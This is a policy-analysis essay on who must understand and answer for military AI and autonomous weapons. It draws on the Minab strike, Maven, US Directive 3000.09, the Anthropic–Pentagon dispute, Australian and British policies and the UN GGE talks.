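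After the strike, Palantir built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some. Such a check was therefore technically possible, although it might not have caught the error at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. The new functions will give staff more reason to expect warnings from Maven, which makes it more important that they know which mistakes it still misses.

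### A thousand targets in a day

US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. The person who approved the school may have had longer than 86 seconds to consider it, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare a fixed target long in advance. The officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven reduced much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. But nobody has reported how long the person who approved the school spent on it.

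According to the officials, the Pentagon had cut staff who helped check target lists, although the time saved on making the lists could have been spent checking them. Hegseth had dismantled most of the units responsible for reducing civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

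If a specialist needed ten minutes to compare each of 1,000 targets with a recent satellite image, the work would take about 167 hours. That is 21 eight-hour days for one person, or just over two for a team of ten. A proper review, which includes mapping where civilians are and looking for less dangerous ways to attack, would take far longer. The officials were not sure that such a review would have saved the school. But the playground was visible from above, and even a brief look at a recent image might have led somebody to question the target.

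Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", so mistakes will happen. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) uses the reports on Lavender to argue that human judgement can become nominal when machines propose targets in overwhelming numbers. Lack of time explains mistakes in Gaza more convincingly than the one at Minab. If B.'s account is accurate, he could not have investigated a man's phone in 20 seconds, however well trained. At Minab, staff had left an error in the database for years, and haste removed the last chances to find it.

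Defenders of the organisational view could therefore accept the reports about Minab and say that the organisation was badly run. It could connect the two databases, require a recent image and restore the civilian-harm team without requiring the approving officer to have expert knowledge of Iranian schools. That seems right, but Lavender is a harder case for them because the missing fact was often not in any file. Somebody would have had to investigate each of about 37,000 people to find out, for example, that a militant had given his phone to his brother.

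### What outsiders cannot yet judge

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike. They concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the report, saying it had achieved nothing for human rights. The finding is not a conviction, and it does not identify which officer should have known what.

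How much blame the approving officer bears depends on what the officer saw. An officer who had the 2018 image and approved the strike anyway would bear much of the blame. If the screen showed only coordinates and the words "naval facility", more of the blame would fall on those who designed the review and on whoever left the label uncorrected. Outsiders cannot tell whether Maven made the strike more likely. Staff working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building, perhaps after several more hours of work.

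Six officers' accounts cannot establish how many strikes in Gaza followed a 20-second check, or whether somebody else examined the same targets more carefully before or afterwards. Nobody outside the IDF can say what the error rate was after the threshold changed. Any logs the systems kept would show which files an officer opened before approving a strike, and for how long.

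## United States policy: Directive 3000.09

The United States has a written policy on who must know what about an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) divides the duties among developers, testers, trainers, senior officials, commanders and operators. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, notes in *Noteworthy* that the 2023 version was the first major update since 2012. The directive is internal policy and does not release anyone from the law of armed conflict.

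The 2023 text may not last much longer. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public sign of a new version.

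### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but it does not define "appropriate" or "judgment". A separate paragraph on conduct requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

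The directive gives no reason for naming both commanders and operators, but other provisions suggest one. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of both. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A commander would usually set those limits, but an operator may be the only person able to see that the weapon is about to exceed them. A rule that named only operators would imply that they must judge everything themselves, which Ekelhof's F-16 pilot does not do even with ordinary bombs. If the rule named only commanders, engineers could neglect the controls that operators need to switch the weapon off.

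The directive leaves open how much judgement the commander and the operator must each exercise. If a commander has studied the mission closely, the department could decide that very little judgement is appropriate for the operator.

The rule covers many weapons that are not autonomous. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The munition that searches an area for any enemy military radar is therefore autonomous, even though people chose the type of target and the area.

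### Who has to do what

The duties, applied to the munition and the four weather radars, look like this:

| Who | Duty under the directive | In the radar case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and testers | Establish how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | Discover the 5% error rate and the effect of heavy rain |
| Interface designers | Make the controls readily understandable to trained operators | Show what the munition is doing and how to deactivate it |
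| The armed services, as trainers | Ensure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do | Teach them that weather radars can trigger it |
| Senior officials | Review certain weapons before development and again before use | Ask whether the design and planned use account for civilian radars |
| Regional and other top commanders | Use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval | Keep it out of conditions that nobody has tested |
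| Those who authorise, direct or operate it | Act with appropriate care and within the law | Consider the four radars before launching |

Testers must look for unexpected behaviour as well as known faults, and the services must keep monitoring the weapon once it is in use, since a change in its software or surroundings can make earlier test results misleading. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not require errors to be eliminated, and it gives no figure for what is acceptable. A senior research official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

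Interfaces must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs by itself. In Trabucco's imaginary case, the interface would have had to tell the operator that the Reaper drone would fire if the operator did not respond. Such an interface might also have warned the Patriot commander in 2003 that readying a launcher would fire a missile.

The services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and use. They must also review the training periodically so that both operators and commanders understand how the weapon functions and what its limitations are in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The directive therefore requires functional understanding, although it doesn't use that term.

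No one in the table has the specific task of combining the error rate with the map. Before development begins, senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to "non-targets", but they cannot know then where a future enemy's weather radars will be. Top commanders must include autonomous weapons in mission planning "as appropriate", and a planner in a well-run headquarters would then ask the testers' question about the radars. In a badly run headquarters, everybody could carry out their listed duties and the commander could still launch without knowing that the risk of a wrongful attack was 18.5%, unless someone interpreted "appropriate care" to include finding out.

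### Senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the weapons enter use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the second-highest officer in the US armed forces take part both times. At the second review, the officials must verify that the weapon has passed realistic tests, that trained operators can readily understand its interface, that training is adequate, and that lawyers have examined the final system. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review.

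The main weapons exempt from this approval are semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot would probably be exempt when defending a base against missiles in automatic mode. The military would still have to test the system and train its crews. But after the Army's 2006 trial, the evaluator could not make anyone correct the crews' training, and an exempt system does not go through the review in which senior officials would have to check that training.

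The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review and its approvals, so the separate duties to test and train remain, though people under time pressure may overlook the distinction.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviews are. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson refused to comment on the process for any particular weapon. There are good reasons to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but even the number of weapons rejected would give some idea of whether the process ever stops one.

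### "Appropriate understanding"

If a weapon uses AI, the directive also requires it to follow the department's five AI Ethical Principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, "relevant personnel" must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how forces are to use it. They must also be able to inspect its methods, data sources and documents.

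Both "relevant" and "appropriate" allow the required knowledge to vary with the job. A tester may need to know which landscapes are missing from the training data, while an operator may need to know only that the weapon is unreliable in snow. This is a sensible way to divide technical knowledge, but an office could also use it to claim that anyone who lacked some information was never relevant.

The United States made a similar commitment internationally in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023 and which dozens of other states have endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding, but it calls on states to train the personnel who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements suited to the context. The training should also reduce the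 risk of automation bias. The declaration is clearer than the "traceable" principle about who needs to understand and why. The training it calls for applies to a commander who approves a launch as well as to the person who operates the console. The declaration, too, leaves open how much understanding is enough.

### What an operator need not know

Under this scheme, an operator need not know the weapon's code, its training data, how its error rate was determined, or the reasoning in its legal review. In the radar case, the operator could leave the count of weather radars and the risk calculation to the commander.

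The operator must know what the weapon does and how it fails. Somebody must have taught the operator that weather radars can trigger the munition and that rain makes this more likely. An operator who then noticed a fifth radar transmitting, and had time to report it or stop the munition, would hardly be showing appropriate care by carrying on. The directive therefore allows operators to lack much of the background knowledge, but still requires them to recognise problems.

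Now suppose the testers never tried the munition in rain. The trainers could not have taught a fault that nobody had found, and an operator who followed the training would not deserve the blame for destroying a weather station. The service that owned the munition had a duty to test it realistically. The Pentagon's operational testing office might have had to judge the tests, and the senior officials should have checked them before approving the munition. A commander who launched it in a storm, knowing it had been tested only in dry weather, would share the blame.

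Many people can therefore be questioned, but the directive sets no penalty and does not rank their responsibility. According to the Lieber Institute, American officials maintain that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve a weapon.

Operators can leave so much to others only if the others do their jobs, and there is some evidence that they do not always manage it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results of its survey of one official per project:

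- six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment;
- four said its requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo;
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it once it was in use.

Teams are supposed to find risks, so the first result is not bad news in itself. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, not all were weapons, and ten projects are too few to represent all 300. The third result is more worrying, because an operator relies on somebody noticing when the old tests no longer apply. The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon had also proposed cutting the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons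 Rules* (2026).

### What a supplier knows: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The directive assigns duties only to the department's offices and personnel. But when the department buys a commercial AI model, much of the technical knowledge stays with the company that trained it. In early 2026 the department and the American company Anthropic publicly disagreed over what such a company may do with that knowledge.

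The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses", MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Anthropic set the limit on weapons because it believed that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

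A developer has special authority only on the model's reliability. It knows how it trained the model, where the model failed in the company's tests and which requests the model tends to refuse. It may know nothing about the mission, the civilians nearby or the sensors that would feed the model. Anthropic could therefore be right that Claude makes too many mistakes for most battlefields and still not know whether the error rate would be acceptable against unmanned boats in an empty sea. The Pentagon's testers could investigate that, but would do it better with the company's records. The directive calls for technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which the department can hardly achieve with a commercial model unless the developer cooperates. However, the directive does not require anyone to consult the developer before the weapon enters use.

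The department claims the right to decide how it lawfully uses a model it has bought. After winning in court in September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The June presidential memorandum makes this a rule for buying AI. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. One argument for this is that commanders, unlike a supplier's executives, are accountable for military operations.

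The need to understand a weapon also gives the Pentagon a reason to object to a model's built-in restrictions. According to the appeals court, restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude had prevented it from performing tasks for government users. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". To understand such a weapon well enough, a commander must be able to predict the model's refusals as well as its mistakes. Testers would have to look both for attacks the weapon should not make, which Anthropic feared, and for failures to attack when it should, which the Pentagon feared. A full list of the model's restrictions would have helped them find the failures to attack, but it would not have given the Pentagon the uses it wanted. Removing a restriction would not make the model any better at telling a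 troop carrier from a bus.

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contract work. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant that law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was considering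 its options, including review by the full court. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This is somewhat overstated, because the department rejected a supplier's veto but left its own directive in force. Still, the rejection makes the directive more important. The Lieber Institute's essay notes that the Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI refers to existing policy requirements for human control. If the agreement follows later changes to that policy, the department can loosen the limits by rewriting it.

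### Does "appropriate" set a minimum?

Critics object that the department never defines "appropriate" and so can apply the word to almost anything. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

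The government replies that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right amount of judgement varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. In Geneva, American diplomats have also opposed a fixed standard for this reason. The Lieber Institute's essay gives the example of a defensive anti-drone system, which may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city.

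This is a good argument against requiring the same amount of supervision everywhere, but a much weaker one against setting any minimum. The crew of the anti-drone system and the person who launches the munition have very different amounts of time, but both need to know what else could trigger their weapon. The directive's training duty comes close to requiring this knowledge. However, training happens in advance, and the directive sets no equivalent test of what somebody must know about a particular area before activating a weapon there.

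The Lieber Institute's essay, which is sympathetic to the directive, credits it with more than it contains. The essay takes it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The directive does require clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, and the AI principles call for an ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. But the definition of an autonomous weapon is not limited to systems that operators can override, so the directive does not guarantee that somebody can stop every attack once it has begun.

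The same wording can also cover different practices. In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV, the new text states that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It adds that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. An operator who starts an attack needs different knowledge from one who watches a machine start it, and the department could call either arrangement appropriate.

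A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require, at a minimum, that weapons let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, from which trainers could learn about faults that the tests had missed. However, a strict duty of supervision could rule out a weapon that loses contact with its operator over open sea, even though it may endanger no civilians there.

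The House committee's version addresses a different gap, which is that the directive applies only to weapons. That probably excludes Maven, the software behind the target list that included the school in Minab. The House draft would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and would treat the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. If the training duty came with either change, the services would have to teach the staff who draw up target lists whether their software checks for out-of-date intelligence.

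## Australian and British policy: controls at every stage from design to use

Australia and Britain describe human control as something an armed force builds up over a weapon's whole life, from the decision to develop it to the inquiry after an attack. The operator is only one of the people involved. This approach requires people to pass on what they learn about the weapon, because the engineer who finds a fault will rarely be present when somebody launches it. Both governments now have rules about this. Their newest rules apply to AI, which not every autonomous weapon uses, so from here on we assume that the radar-hunting munition does.

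### Australia's "System of Control"

Australia presented its approach to the GGE in a 2019 working paper. Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, explains this approach using the example of a soldier's rifle. Long before the soldier fires, the government has chosen to buy the rifle, and others have checked that it performs as expected and that soldiers can lawfully use it. Somebody has taught the soldier how it works and what its limits are, and orders restrict when and how the soldier may fire.

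The Australian system applies the same thinking to autonomous weapons in nine stages, which may stretch over decades. These are the main controls, with the knowledge each depends on:

| Control | Who exercises it | What they have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | The government | What the weapon is for and what the law requires |
| Design | Developers | Which judgements the weapon cannot make |
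| Testing | Testers | How often it errs, and in what conditions |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | What the test data imply about lawful use |
| Training and certification | Trainers and operators | How to use the weapon and where its limits lie |
| Limits on use | Staff who write rules of engagement and targeting directives | Which uses the earlier stages approved |
| Command | The commander who deploys the weapon | The military situation, and which civilians are in the area |
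| Evaluation afterwards | Reviewers | What the weapon did, and which earlier stage needs correcting |

Some of these controls remove the need for people at later stages to know about a weapon's limitations. Sanders gives the example of weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which depends on the time, the place and the state of the fighting. If a weapon cannot assess those factors adequately, programmers or planners can block its use for strikes that require that assessment. Similarly, the munition's designers could make it hold fire in heavy rain, and the limit would work even if nobody at the launch knew of the testers' warning.

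Sanders points out that under this approach a fully autonomous weapon, with suitable design and limits, could attack lawfully with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Boulanin and colleagues insist on human judgement about each attack. Whether the Australian approach meets that requirement depends on whether the decision to deploy covers an hour over one mapped area or a month of patrols.

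In Sanders's account, nobody responsible for a stage has to know everything the others know. The commander comes closest, but may see only the rules that others have distilled from the tests. Sanders thinks Australia still has to work out what standard the machine must meet, how limits set at early stages bind people at later ones, and how the accepted risks add up. The system consists mostly of what a modern military already does when it buys and uses weapons. That makes it familiar and easy to adopt, but a military could claim to comply without giving autonomy any special thought.

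More stages can make a warning more or less likely to arrive, depending on how they connect. Suppose the testers' warning about rain has to go through five offices in turn, and each passes it on 95% of the time. The chance that it reaches the launch is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so it gets lost nearly one time in four. If there are two independent routes of this length, one through the operator's training and the other through the rules of engagement, the chance that the warning gets lost on both is only about 5%. Layers of control therefore help most when they do not depend on one another. More routes would not help if the testers never tried the munition in rain, because there would be no warning to pass on.

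### An accountable officer for each stage

*Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) described all the country's defence technologies as subject to "multi-layered control measures", including testing and training. The Australian Department of Defence's new *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for an AI system at each point in its life. The officer changes when, for example, the system moves from acquisition into service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations and tell the next officer about them. The handover must also cover how people are meant to control the system and the limits of that arrangement. Officers may delegate tasks but stay accountable, and everybody else remains accountable for their own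 contribution.

The duty to communicate is the most useful part of the Australian rule. A record that is not passed on, like the analyst's remark about the school in Minab, would not satisfy the rule, at least when responsibility for a system changes hands.

The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who are responsible for a type of equipment rather than a particular attack. One of them should know the munition's error rate, but might never see a map of the area where somebody plans to use it. The commander who does see the map comes under a more general requirement that defence personnel exercise "informed judgement and care" when they use AI, but the policy does not specify how informed they must be.

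The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) criticises the policy for saying little about how the army, navy and air force will carry it out, giving no detail on testing, and reading more like a statement of intent. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, considers the same gap from a commander's point of view. In its scenario, an ally's AI recommends a target, and analysts whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours building the case for it. The commander has ninety seconds to approve the strike, including thirty for the legal officer's advice, and has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. According to the article, the policy "does not yet define the operational standard", so the commander invents a procedure on the spot.

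This is a case of decision support, but one of the article's remedies would also suit the munition. The operator would state the recommendation, the system's confidence, the model that produced it and any doubts about its data, and the commander would have to acknowledge each item before approving. If the list also included the civilian radars in the search area and the weather forecast, the commander could not launch without hearing about them. Someone would still need to work out beforehand what the radars and the forecast meant together, because ninety seconds leaves little time to do so. The article also reminds its readers that they can reject a recommendation.

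### The British principle of "Understanding"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set five ethical principles for military AI. One of them, "Understanding", requires that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. The American "traceable" principle similarly asks for an appropriate understanding among "relevant personnel", and both wordings can be read broadly. The British principle is more helpful because it mentions outputs. An operator may know in general how the munition finds radars and still not know how much to trust a particular match on the screen.

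*What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, a training card from a project with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, counts developers, operators, decision-makers and other stakeholders as relevant individuals. This covers nearly everybody, so the important question is how much each of them must understand.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, requires staff to identify each group that deals with a system, analyse what the group does with it, and work out from this how much the group needs to understand. The directive does not require anyone to know everything about the system. If secrecy, privacy or a company's intellectual property prevents full disclosure, staff should find another way to give people enough understanding. For example, a tester who cannot show an operator classified radar data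 could still tell the operator that the munition is unreliable in heavy rain.

The directive concedes that it can be impossible to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision. The ministry answers that performance is what matters, and that testing can establish the overall level of risk. But an overall figure can hide the worst cases, and testers who do not know why the munition makes mistakes may not think to separate the results from wet and dry days.

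A House of Lords committee reported on AI in weapon systems in 2023, between the principle and the directive. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024) quotes the report's description of automation and autonomy as lying on a spectrum of human supervision. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the UK Government welcomed the committee's "thorough and thought-provoking analysis" and accepted that AI posed significant challenges in defence, but held that the armed forces had to embrace it to keep their technological edge.

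The directive also treats autonomy as a continuum, so staff must analyse how a system divides tasks between people and machine in every operating mode. Such an analysis of Patriot might have revealed, before anyone ordered the launchers readied, the danger of combining automatic mode with launchers on standby.

### Roles, documents and training

Each of the ministry's main component organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and The Conversation reports that they have done so. This officer must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has proper checks and clearly defined roles. When a system moves from development into operational use, the outgoing officer must make sure that the receiving organisation has set up its own lines of accountability. The incoming officer must understand and accept the risk of using the system.

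The level of approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after precautions. Component organisations can approve projects with minor or moderate risks, while major risks go to department-wide committees. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. Senior approvers need less technical detail than the project team, but they can't judge a risk that the team has rated too low to refer to them.

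The directive denies that the operator alone is responsible for how an AI system behaves. For every agreed context of use, staff must set out where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable, and they must review both if the context changes. This is the closest either country's policy comes to describing the whole arrangement, but it covers who does what and leaves out technical facts such as how weather radars affect the munition.

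That information belongs in other documents. Along with a model, developers must supply the information people need to use it at an informed level of risk, including its known errors and weaknesses. They must also define the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain, and tell operators and risk owners what those conditions are. Testers must test the system at the edges of those conditions and show that it behaves safely outside them. The ministry expects limits on area, time or function to keep the risk within bounds.

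Operators and the people who decide whether to use a system both need training in its behaviour, its limitations and how far to trust it in different conditions. The directive says it is essential that this training include unusual cases that put people and machine under strain. A descending Tornado with a failed transponder would have been a useful training case for the Patriot crews.

It is harder to say how much of this happens in practice. Many of the directive's provisions on explanations and training needs use "should", which marks a recommended step, rather than the compulsory "must". When the ministry issued the directive, it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles, so trainers had no agreed standard for what an operator of such a system ought to know. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting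 tools were still in development. Projects that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will do so.

The ministry has done some of this work since. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, organised around a system's life cycle. The second part of *JSP 936*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of applying the first part. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

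### Who would compare the error rate with the map?

Applied to the munition and the four weather radars, the two schemes look like this:

| Step | Australia's 2026 policy | Britain's JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Record the error rate and the effect of rain | The Accountable Officer documents the limitations | Developers list known errors and weaknesses |
| Pass the record on | The outgoing officer communicates it to the next | The new senior officer must understand and accept the risk |
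| Teach the users | The Accountable Officer ensures training that matches the risk | Trainers cover limits and unusual cases |
| Compare the record with the map | Nobody in particular, though users must exercise informed judgement | Probably whoever owns the risk of the launch |
| Answer for a wrongful attack | An identifiable defence official | The person named as ultimately responsible for that use |

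Both schemes handle the first three steps well, as long as people follow them. The fourth is difficult because the map is produced outside the weapon's life cycle. Developers pass knowledge of the munition to testers, who pass it to the officers who bring it into service. The map comes from intelligence staff who may never have heard of the munition, and the two kinds of knowledge are combined only when somebody plans an attack.

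Britain's rule about design conditions gives a partial answer. The directive requires monitoring to ensure that a system stays within its approved conditions. If those conditions excluded heavy rain and areas with civilian weather radars, somebody would have to check the map and the forecast, and would find that the planned search area breaks the limits. But if the developers had written only "over land, in all weathers", the same check would show no breach, despite the four radars. The directive also doesn't specify who must do the monitoring.

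The directive gives risk owners a more explicit duty. When a changing environment creates considerable uncertainty, they must understand that uncertainty and tell everyone involved in operating the system about it. A commander who owned the risk of the launch would therefore need to know what the 5% error rate meant in an area with four weather radars. However, the directive leaves risk management to the ministry's general rules and does not itself make that commander the risk owner.

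Australia's 2019 system covers planning as well as design and testing, because it includes targeting directives and command. An Accountable Officer who had passed on the error rate would have done what the 2026 policy requires. The commander, or a staff officer acting for the commander, would then be the obvious person to compare that rate with the map. The same is true in Britain, but neither country's policy specifically assigns that person the comparison, and nor does the American directive.

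### A name at every stage

Sanders warns that when responsibility is spread across a whole system, people may treat legal compliance as someone else's problem, and accountability may become diffuse when the system fails. A long list of controls can make this worse, because someone reassured that a weapon has passed nine stages of control may not notice that none of them addressed the most important question.

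Both governments can answer the criticism by pointing to an identifiable authority at each stage for any particular system. Australia has its Accountable Officer, and Britain has its senior officers and a person who is ultimately responsible for each agreed use. The British directive also requires an analysis to ensure that no accountability gap remains. The UK Ministry of Defence seems to invite the criticism by writing in its 2022 AI strategy that there is "no single overall owner for AI in Defence", but the ministry uses AI for everything from personnel work to weapons, and no single official could sensibly own all of that.

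This improves on the Army's 2006 Patriot trial, after which nobody was obliged to correct the crews' training. If the munition destroyed a weather station, investigators in either country would know whom to question. An officer who had accepted the munition without reading about its errors could hardly claim that they were someone else's responsibility.

But naming people does not ensure that they understand the risk. After the attack, every officer could show that they had kept accurate records and passed them on, while the official ultimately accountable might be a capability manager who had never heard of the weather station. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would then fail, because nobody had both understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it. The Australian and British rules are more reliable at ensuring that someone accepts responsibility than at ensuring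 that they understand the risk.

The easiest way to ensure that someone understands the weapon would be to have an officer compare the test results with the map before every launch, a role that Miller's account suggests. Both governments could add this role without abandoning their schemes, since the Australian system already includes command and the British directive already has risk owners.

Britain could make the duty explicit by updating its policy on responsible AI. The Ministry of Defence told its AI ethics advisers in December 2025 that it was considering an update, according to its *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The advisers suggested adding case studies that show who makes decisions besides the senior officers for responsible AI. They also asked for more emphasis on ways for a human to disagree with the machine, and for an explanation of the human's role as a "legal and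 moral point/node".

Richard Moyes of Article 36 attended the meeting, as did Merel Ekelhof in a personal capacity. The minutes do not record who proposed the phrase, but "point" suits Article 36's idea of informed judgement on each attack, and "node" suits Ekelhof's idea of distributed control. One person could be both a point and a node if they received the test results and the map.

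## The United Nations talks: who must judge, control and understand

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked by consensus, so one state could block any sentence that gave a duty to a particular person. By its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, almost all the delegations accepted that lawful use of an autonomous weapon needs human judgement. They disagreed about whose judgement was needed and when, and about how much the text should say about understanding the weapon.

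Much of the record of that session consists of unofficial transcripts that the UN produces by automatic speech recognition. One of them, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), covers the afternoon of 1 September, when delegates debated the human role. Some phrases in it are garbled, so quotations from it may not be exact. Paragraph numbers are also unreliable because they changed between drafts. The rule on legal reviews was paragraph 39 on 2 September and paragraph 37 on 4 September.

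### From the chain of command to "those responsible for their use"

American diplomats still cite a conclusion from the GGE's 2019 report that "human beings" must apply the main rules on attacks through "a chain of responsible command and control". This suits the organisational view well, since it places the duty on a line of authority without specifying who in that line must know what the weapon will do.

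A chair's summary from an earlier round of talks was more precise. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, it proposed that states ensure "a human operator or commander" exercises judgement over the operational context. If the "or" means that the commander's judgement is enough, the operator of the radar-hunting munition could know very little about the area and the state would still satisfy the proposal.

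The timing of the judgement was also unsettled. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether humans could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. If so, the person who judges might be a planner who drew the search area that morning and has since gone off duty.

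By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had a full draft, which describes the people involved in five different ways:

| Whom the December 2025 draft names | What they are to do |
|---|---|
| "A human" within a responsible chain of command | Assess legal obligations, especially concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets |
| "Those responsible for their use" | Anticipate and control the weapon's effects |
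| People in the chain of command, and human operators | Receive guidance, training and instructions |
| "Personnel" | Learn the capabilities and limits of the autonomous functions in the expected circumstances of use |
| States, parties to a conflict, and individuals | Remain accountable for their decisions |

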